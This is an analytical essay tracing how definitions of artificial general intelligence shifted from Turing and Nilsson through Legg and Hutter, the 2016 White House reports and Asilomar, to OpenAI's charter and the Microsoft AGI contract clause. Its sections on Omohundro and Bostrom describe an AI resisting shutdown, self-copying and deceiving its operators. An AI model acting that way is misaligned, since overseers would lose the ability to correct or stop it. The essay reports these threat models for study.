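# How the meaning of artificial general intelligence has changed in policy debate

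## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad ability at or near the human level. Researchers, companies and legislators all use the term but disagree about what a system must do to qualify. U.S. Senator Mike Rounds's 2025 bill, *S. 2604*, defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

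A program that answers any question as well as an expert, but does nothing until somebody types, would meet the Senate definition. It would be hard to argue that it meets the charter's definition, because a program that waits for every instruction is not highly autonomous.

### Five components

Definitions of AGI draw on five components: generality, performance level, autonomy, goals and economic effect. A definition can require some of them and omit the rest.

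Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI", which classes AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow. On this scale, a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but the paper leaves open which tasks to include. Whether physical tasks should count is disputed. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" requires a machine to enter an ordinary home and work out how to make coffee, which no system without a body can do, however well it reasons. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality in steps, from a single game up to every human cognitive task.

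Performance level is how well the system does those tasks, which is hard to settle because it depends on whom the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues set their "Competent" grade at the median of skilled adults and their "Exceptional" grade at the 99th percentile. For English writing, they would count only adults who are literate and fluent. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, so a system could pass the first comparison and fail the second. The highest level on the DeepMind scale is artificial superintelligence, a general system that outperforms every human.

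Researchers measure both of these components with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It can settle arguments only about those tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, warns that the party claiming to have reached AGI may also choose the tasks, and a narrow test can then make a system look general. Morris and colleagues wanted testers to keep adding new tasks for this reason. They declined to set a pass mark but expected it to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

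Autonomy is the ability to act for long periods without human direction or approval. It comes up often in discussions of AI agents, which are AI systems that take sequences of actions with tools or software to complete a task. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", even among the leading companies. OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes a model that directs its own process and use of tools.

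The people who build an agent partly decide how much autonomy it has. Lassiter and Bent describe a scale by Feng and colleagues that grades autonomy by the user's role. It runs from operator, where the agent acts only when asked, to observer, where the user can read the activity log but cannot change what the agent does. The same coding model could be at either end, depending on whether its developer makes it ask before each edit. Feng and colleagues conclude that designers can set autonomy independently of capability. Morris and colleagues similarly write that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy".

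Ability and autonomy are not completely separate. Nobody can sensibly leave a system alone for a day if it loses track of its plan after an hour, and on the DeepMind scale full autonomy is expected to become workable only at the top two levels. But greater ability does not force anyone to grant more autonomy. *AGI is what you want it to be*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes a hypothetical model that could transform every kind of office work, but only when prompted. If AGI requires agency, a programmer could turn this model into AGI by putting it in a simple loop that keeps prompting it. The newsletter argues that nobody would accept this, and that AGI need not involve agency. A defender of the charter's wording could reply that a loop does not make a model reliable enough to work unsupervised. That seems right for a weak model, but much less obviously so for a strong one.

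A definition can also specify whether the system pursues goals, how complicated they are, and who chose them. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, has a single goal, to maximise its chance of winning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its goal complexity as low, even though a win takes a long and difficult sequence of moves. Neither the Senate bill's definition nor the charter's mentions goals.

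Economic effect is the work that a system does, or could do, in place of people. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which a machine must perform an economically important job at least as well as the humans who hold it. Suppose a program can prepare company accounts as well as an accountant, but the law requires a human to do the job. The program's work counts toward AGI if the definition requires only the ability to replace workers, but not if workers must actually have been replaced. Morris and colleagues prefer to define AGI by ability, because otherwise its existence would depend partly on legal and social obstacles. They also note that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as those needing emotional intelligence, have no clear price.

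Some tests measure several components at once. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1 million over several months. The score is economic, but the system would also need to carry out a long plan with little or no help. If it failed, an observer couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability to make money or the ability to carry out such a plan.

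### Working alone, having a goal, choosing a goal

People debating AGI often conflate three things a system might do: act without supervision, pursue a goal someone else set, and form its own goals. A Waymo robotaxi does the first two but not the third.

A Waymo passenger picks a destination, and the car drives there with nobody at the wheel. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the car's autonomy as high, one step short of full, because Waymo monitors it remotely and it may request human help in unusual situations. The car also pursues a goal, balancing safety, speed and comfort along the way. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes a self-driving car's destination, a transient goal, from its safety constraints, which are goals that hold throughout the drive. The passenger chose the destination and engineers chose the constraints, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the car one level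 below systems that generate their own goals.

When the car decides to change lanes or let a cyclist pass, it forms sub-goals that serve the trip the passenger asked for. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) likewise ranks a system that adapts sub-goals to reach an assigned objective below one that generates long-term objectives independently of its users' prompts. This distinction is less clear when the assignment is vague. An agent told to "improve our sales" has to work out what would count as an improvement, as a new employee would. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top level of goal complexity covers both interpreting underspecified objectives, which is an ordinary skill, and generating goals, which is much more worrying.

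Papers define autonomy differently, which makes all of this harder to follow. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "weak autonomy" to mean choosing one's own actions under goals that others set, and "strong autonomy" to mean setting the goals too. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, bases autonomy on authority. An agent is autonomous only if nobody holds a mandate over it that they can revoke, so a coding agent completing a developer's task is merely "delegated", even if it works alone. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats freedom from outside control and generating one's own goals as a single property.

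The confusion dates back to at least the 1990s. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a 1997 definition by Franklin and Graesser, in which an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda", and a 1999 one by Wooldridge, in which agents act autonomously to meet their "design objectives". Official texts have a related problem. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks on agentic AI and found that legal definitions consistently confuse what a model can do with how developers build an agent around it.

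Using three separate terms is clearer. Autonomy is working without direction or approval. Goal-directedness is behaviour organised around reaching an outcome, whoever set it. Self-directed goals are goals that a system forms or changes itself, beyond what its developers or users intended.

The choice of name affects what a regulator would try to prevent. A regulator concerned about too little supervision would need monitoring and a way to stop the system. One concerned about complicated goals would need better methods of checking what the system is pursuing, since a person can't just compare its output with the instruction. A system can also do serious harm without any self-directed goals. Morris and colleagues give the example of an AI that deceives its operators to achieve a goal they specified badly. That could lead to loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human oversight and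 people cannot readily correct it.

According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), current systems still act mostly on prompts, preset objectives or reward functions. If so, a law that covered only systems that set their own goals would miss most of today's AI, including agents that complete long tasks alone.

### What policymakers use a definition for

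In policy, people use a definition of AGI to draw attention to a problem, to trigger a duty or a contract term, or to mark out what is forbidden. The Senate bill uses one to draw attention. It would create a steering committee of senior defence officials to study progress toward AGI and have the Defense Department report to Congress by January 31, 2027. If the definition is loose, the committee can read more widely or argue about the wording in its report, but nobody pays a fine or loses a licence. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that a term meant only as shared vocabulary can be vaguer than one used to reach a binding verdict.

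Vagueness at this stage still has a small drawback. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms in the field, cites research which found that policymakers tend to prefer definitions of AI based on human-like performance, while AI researchers tend to prefer ones based on technical function. The people who did this research suggested that the policymakers' preference might lead them to focus on future threats. However, a committee can correct a bad emphasis at its next meeting.

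An unclear definition matters more in a contract. Under a term that the newsletter Interconnects quotes, once OpenAI's board decided that a system was AGI, that system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Valuable rights therefore depended on the definition of AGI, and each company had a financial reason to interpret it differently. Interconnects expected a judge or jury to end up deciding what AGI means. LawAI notes that courts in many places read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which can differ from expert usage, so a court might not define AGI as an engineer would.

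With a ban, people need to know where the line is before they act. A developer should not have to spend a fortune training a model before learning that it is illegal. If a law forbade AI that "matches human intelligence", a cautious company might abandon harmless work while a bolder one carried on and risked losing in court. Aguilera Briones allows for one exception, which is that those who want protective action to start early may rationally accept false alarms. That supports a broad rule but gives little reason for a vague one, since a broad rule can still be clear.

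Lawmakers can avoid much of the vagueness by using a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of computing operations that a developer uses to train a model. The developer can estimate that number in advance, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. But the number is only a proxy for what lawmakers care about, and it can become a less accurate one. As a warning, LawAI cites US export controls from the 1990s, which concerned the speed of computers rather than the training of models. The controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers kept getting faster, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade.

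### The claim and how to test it

One claim is that the meaning of AGI has moved from capability, which benchmarks can measure, toward autonomy and self-directed goals. Checking which of the five components each definition requires would test this claim. A definition requires a component only if a system without it would fail the definition. For example, the Senate bill lists "agentic algorithms" among the subjects for the committee to study, but a system could be AGI under the bill without being an agent, so the bill does not require autonomy. Autonomy and self-directed goals need separate entries because a definition can require one without the other.

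| Definition | Generality | Performance level | Autonomy | Goals | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans | Required | Not mentioned | Required, as the yardstick |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" (2023) | Most cognitive tasks | At least the median skilled adult | Graded on a separate scale | Not required | Not required |
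| U.S. Senate bill (July 2025) | Most cognitive tasks | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) | The breadth of human cognition | A well-educated adult | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Aguilera Briones reads the charter differently, treating its position on autonomy as one that can be inferred but is not stated. But the words "highly autonomous" make it plain enough that the system must work without much direction. The charter does not state whether the system must also set its own goals, which is the question Aguilera Briones's criterion addresses.

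Only the oldest of these four definitions requires autonomy, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But four definitions are far too few to settle the question, and they were written for different purposes. A scientist designing a test has reasons to leave autonomy out that a legislator worried about loss of control does not share, so it would be fairer to compare bills with earlier bills and company definitions with earlier company definitions.

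## The first definitions and the first official responses, 1950 to 2017

OpenAI's charter has the oldest definition in that table, but researchers had been proposing ways to recognise a generally intelligent machine for nearly seventy years before it. Some early proposals require autonomy and others don't address it, so the supposed shift toward autonomy has no clear starting point.

### Turing's imitation game

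The British mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He reasoned that if the meaning of "think" depends on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could settle the matter. He considered this absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's test, an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

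The participants communicate by typing, so looks and voices don't affect the result and the machine is not at a disadvantage for lacking a body. The questions can cover almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet, finds checkmate, and takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum. The answer is wrong by a hundred, an error a person could easily make.

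The game therefore tests little besides generality, measured against ordinary people. The machine only has to reply when someone writes to it, and the rules set its goal.

Turing raised an objection to his own test. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and fail the game for that reason. Turing called this objection very strong and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. This reply was enough for his purpose, but a regulator could not rely on such a test, because a powerful system may be unable to pass for a person.

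### Where the phrase came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in the 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. In it, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland considered how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might upset the military balance between states. He defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Such systems had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

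He therefore worried about what would happen if machines replaced people in war and arms production. People limit how fast a country can arm and fight, because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes resist being sent into senseless wars. Without them, a war machine "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance". A fully automated production system could also build more of itself, so a country that started late might never catch up, and each rival would have a reason to start first.

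Gubrud discussed the idea that machines would escape human control, but he was more afraid that rival states might use machines that obeyed them against each other. He therefore wanted states to adopt arms control with intrusive inspections, a treaty against weapons in space and, eventually, a single international security system.

AI researchers took no notice of the paper, and the phrase was later invented again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

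The futurist Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for roughly the same thing. Goertzel disliked the implication that all other AI was weak, since IBM's Deep Blue was strong at chess. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" to mean something else, the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel had reservations about the new name too, and conceded that no real system would ever be totally general.

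The editors wanted to separate their subject from narrow AI, meaning programs that each do one specific task, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of historical definitions, reproduces the book's description of AGI systems: they have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems that they did not know about when they were created. The book also distinguished AGI from purely theoretical work with no details of how to build anything. Goertzel (2007) later described an AGI system as able to reflect on itself and to learn and adapt creatively.

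So the definition that spread the term among AI researchers required some autonomy, which is evidence against the idea that autonomy was a late addition. But "autonomous self-control" doesn't specify how long the system must work unsupervised or whether it chooses its own goals. The requirement also didn't last. By 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described AGI as the emerging term for "real" AI and named generality as the characteristic that existing systems lacked.

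A system can have many skills without being general. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that engineers build by combining the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Individual people have a similar profile, but the Kludge AI might not be able to solve an unfamiliar problem or apply what it had learned in one field to another. A test made up only of familiar tasks might not reveal this weakness.

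### Nilsson's count of jobs

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in a 2005 article and meant it to be more demanding than Turing's game. The test measures progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the article at length.

Nilsson took the jobs in his test from a public employment listing. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), said the full list had more than 1,500 jobs and showed a sample of 22, among them proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. A program that could do only the work of the sample's financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader would score 4 out of 22, or about 18%. Each job counts equally, however many people hold it, so weighting the jobs by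 employment would change the score. Because much of the list is manual work, no system without a body could score near 100%. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking what else they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

MIRI points out that Nilsson then relaxed the test to require only the capability to automate the jobs. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. OpenAI's charter later used a similar economic standard.

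The employment test does not mention autonomy, but some of the jobs require it. A hotel manager, for example, has to act without being told to. The test is therefore stricter than Turing's game, in which the machine never has to take the initiative.

The main weakness of Nilsson's test is that 1,500 separate narrow programs could pass it together. Nilsson argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job, but his score counts only the jobs done. Earlier researchers had misjudged chess in a similar way. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, largely by searching enormous numbers of moves, and could do nothing else.

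### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would work for any machine and would not depend on human tests at all. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to one idea, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned this into a formula:

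Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that takes in what has happened so far and chooses the next action. An environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and wins a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

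V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. The set E contains every such environment that a computer program could describe, including those that involve chance.

K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

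The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Somebody who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will score well under this weighting.

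Suppose only two environments exist, a coin game with a complexity of 2 bits and chess with a complexity of 5 bits. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. One agent plays perfect chess but is useless at the coin game, while the other learns slowly but can learn a little of anything.

| Agent | Reward in coin game (weight 1/4) | Reward in chess (weight 1/32) | Total score |
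|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.031 = 0.031 |
| General learner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.003 = 0.203 |

The general learner scores more than six times as much. A plain average of the two rewards would have put the specialist slightly ahead, by 0.5 to 0.45, so the result depends on the weighting. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

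The weighting is also the most disputed part of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is persuasive if the measure is meant to predict usefulness, because the situations people care about may not be the simple ones.

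Complexity also depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits and the coin game 5. The specialist would then score 0.25 and the general learner 0.05, which reverses the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which agent ranks as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but had no elegant solution.

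Nobody can compute the measure exactly. If a researcher finds a 100-bit program that describes an environment, the environment's complexity is at most 100 bits. To prove that it is exactly 100, the researcher would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs eventually stop, so there is no general way to find the exact complexity. The measure is also a sum over infinitely many environments, and a tester can try only some of them.

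Legg and Hutter defended their uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing it with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passes exactly those tests. They thought it better to define the ideal cleanly and keep improving the tests. The same reasoning applies to any benchmark for AGI, since developers can train a system on a fixed set of tasks. But a legal definition has to be something an inspector can check. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to make the definition practical by testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated programs.

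An agent scores nothing on the measure unless it pursues a goal, so goal-directedness is part of the definition. But the agent cannot set its own goals, because the environment determines what earns rewards. Legg and Hutter considered letting the agent control its own rewards and concluded that this would make the framework meaningless, because the perfect agent would award itself the maximum forever. They compared this to taking drugs. The measure has no pass mark, and they were unsure how well a human would score on it.

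### From ability to what a system would pursue

While Legg and Hutter asked how well an agent reaches its goal, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) what else it would do in pursuing that goal. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers took precautions, he argued, a sufficiently advanced version would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

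The robot picks the actions that it expects will lead to the most good chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so staying on is useful. More computing power is useful too, because it lets the robot search more moves. The robot also has a reason to protect its goal, because its future self would stop pursuing chess if somebody rewrote that goal. None of this requires the robot to fear death or crave power. A system meant to cure a disease or make paperclips could reason in the same way.

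Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Philosophers now call this part of it instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's examples included self-preservation, keeping the current goal intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He added a second claim, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both are right, a very intelligent system might pursue something worthless, and people could not count on it to become wise enough to stop.

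On Omohundro's and Bostrom's account, a system can become dangerous without ever rejecting its instructions, because it can form goals of its own while pursuing the one it was assigned. The chess robot never changes the final goal that its designers gave it, but it forms another goal, to prevent anyone from switching it off. Its designers never intended that goal, whereas a robotaxi's designers do intend it to decide when to change lanes.

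Neither writer made this behaviour part of a definition. According to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition covers only generality and performance level. The claims about goals are predictions about what such an intellect would do, so a reader could accept the definition and reject all of them.

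In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the argument assumes an agent that acts on the world to achieve a goal, whereas much useful software is a tool that works out an answer and displays it. Google Maps, for example, finds the best route but does not try to make the driver take it, and it has no reason to resist being closed. Karnofsky thought that a far more capable system could work the same way and that the safety debate had neglected this option.

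Bostrom replied in the book that a tool may not stay harmless once it has to search for plans that people could not have thought of. A powerful search may find a plan that meets its criterion in a destructive way, and the user may approve it without understanding it. The writer Gwern Branwen added in 2016 that developers would have strong reasons to turn tools into agents anyway, because a system that acts by itself is faster and more useful than one that waits for approval.

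These replies are good reasons not to treat every question-answering system as safe. But Branwen is making a prediction about developers' incentives, which does not refute Karnofsky's distinction.

### The first official judgements

In the mid-2010s, "AGI" was still an awkward term to use with outsiders. When Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts about future AI, they avoided it because they thought it would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

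The Obama administration took up the subject in October 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council defined "General AI", also called AGI, as a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. This definition omits autonomy, which the council discussed separately, for systems such as self-driving cars, as the ability to operate with little or no human control.

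The council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow AI and General AI, and noted that decades of attempts to reach General AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was at least decades away. Conditt (2016) repeated the estimate in *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report*, telling readers that machines that learn and respond as humans do were decades away.

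The officials knew about the argument that superintelligent machines might escape human control. They concluded that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy, because the government's near-term policies should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, they said, the government should address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed and fund research on the longer-term ones.

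That was reasonable if General AI was decades away, but if the forecast was wrong, the government might need powers that take years to legislate, and work on privacy would not supply them. The council provided a partial safeguard by recommending that the government watch for milestones in AI and that industry help keep it informed. One milestone it suggested was a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning, which is close to an entry on Nilsson's list of jobs.

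In December 2016, a follow-up White House report on employment judged broad human-level intelligence very unlikely within 20 years, but expected machines to match and exceed people on "more and more tasks". The administration called for aggressive policy action to help the workers who lost out, and its case for acting did not depend on General AI arriving or even being defined.

A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers and others together at Asilomar in California. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of those present. The principles had no legal force. The White House council had endorsed a forecast, but the Asilomar group advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there was no consensus on those limits.

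Goals and autonomy were much more prominent at Asilomar than in Washington. Under one principle, designers should ensure that the goals of "highly autonomous" systems align with human values. OpenAI used the phrase "highly autonomous" in its charter the following year. Under another principle, AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

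That wording avoids the argument over what counts as human-level because it applies to what a system does to itself, however intelligent it is. But the word "designed" seems to exclude systems that start improving and copying themselves without being designed to, which Omohundro had warned about. The principle also doesn't specify who should impose the measures or how to judge whether they are strict enough. California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in a 2018 resolution, which placed no duties on developers.

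## OpenAI's charter and the contract that depended on it, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published its charter in April 2018, fifteen months after the Asilomar meeting. The charter commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". About a week later, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, gave written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2018) described the goal as ensuring that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits everyone, which is much vaguer.

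### The eleven words

To test whether a system is "highly autonomous", somebody would have to decide how long it must work unaided and what counts as help. An examiner could give it a month-long job, such as organising a conference, and count how often a person had to step in. But developers choose how often a system asks for permission, so a cautious company could keep a very capable model from qualifying by making it ask often. To test the model fairly, the examiner would have to remove those restrictions first, but a dangerous system could do the most damage without them.

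"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that company definitions of this kind could refer to the best person at each task, a random person, an average, or many people together. The phrase also doesn't specify what to measure. Suppose a program translates a contract slightly worse than a professional, but in four seconds and for a few cents. Many customers would choose the program, while a panel of translators would probably rate its translation lower.

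Whether a system can do "most" economically valuable work depends on how the work is counted. In a clinic with one surgeon who earns $400,000 a year and nine clerks who earn $40,000 each, a system that could replace every clerk but not the surgeon would cover 90% of the jobs but only 47% of the pay. The examiner would also have to fix the list of work on a particular date, because once machines do a job cheaply, people spend less on it and more of the money goes to work machines still can't do. A system judged against each new year's economy might therefore never reach "most".

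"Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing as well as accountancy, because the charter makes no exception for physical labour. The phrase seems to exclude unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, although the same work would count if a nanny were paid to do it.

People often quote the definition loosely, which changes its meaning. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable "cognitive tasks as well or better than a human". That version is much easier to satisfy because it leaves out autonomy and physical work, and a system only has to equal people. OpenAI has also shortened the definition, to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. This version doesn't mention work or autonomy, though autonomy was in the company's 2018 definition, years before the current debate about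 AI agents.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply this, OpenAI would have to estimate the odds that a rival will soon meet the charter's definition of AGI, which nobody has made testable, and the charter gives no outsider the power to check the estimate.

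### The Microsoft clause

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm in return for up to $20 billion of its future profits, according to a January 2026 court ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). Microsoft also got the exclusive right to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The deal excluded AGI itself, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained it (Fortune, 2024).

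This arrangement favoured OpenAI. Microsoft was paying for technology but could lose the most valuable version of it through a vote in which it had no part. The charter also defined AGI so loosely that the board could defend almost any date for declaring that it had been achieved.

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a very different test for AGI. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

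That figure makes sense as a repayment condition, though it looks arbitrary as a measure of intelligence. According to the January 2026 order, Microsoft's three investments entitled it to at most $20 billion, $12 billion and, initially, $60 billion, a total of $92 billion. On this reading, Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay it nearly everything it was due. The $60 billion cap was also set to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, so if the test followed the caps, it would have become harder to pass over time.

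The profit test favoured Microsoft and dropped everything in the charter's definition except the economics. A company could pass it by selling enough people a fairly ordinary chatbot with no autonomy or superhuman ability. Fletcher and Khan argue that if the test depends on ordinary income and costs, the clause simply gives Microsoft a period, perhaps ten years, in which to profit. But the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a new system had that ability long before it earned the money.

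That may be why the test did not end the argument. In 2025 Microsoft was pressing to remove the clause, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI executives, including CEO Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark. Fortune reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft would have had little reason to worry if the requirement of $100 billion in profits had been firm.

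In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement. Under its terms, OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

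Microsoft gained the most from these changes to the clause. OpenAI could no longer cut it off by declaring AGI, and Microsoft was now free to pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The contract therefore relied on expert judgement to verify AGI and on compute thresholds to limit this work by Microsoft. OpenAI kept some control, since the panel would have nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, and they published no test for AGI. Without a test, two competent experts could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

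In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that their own deal still stood. The statement, which Microsoft published, said that the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for recognising it had not changed. The panel would still decide whether AGI had been reached, with the same consequences. This mostly reassured Microsoft, whose licence remained exclusive. The statement did not quote the definition, so outsiders still had only the reported profit figure to go on. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* judged that such an opaque agreement, with so much money at stake, made a contractual dispute almost inevitable.

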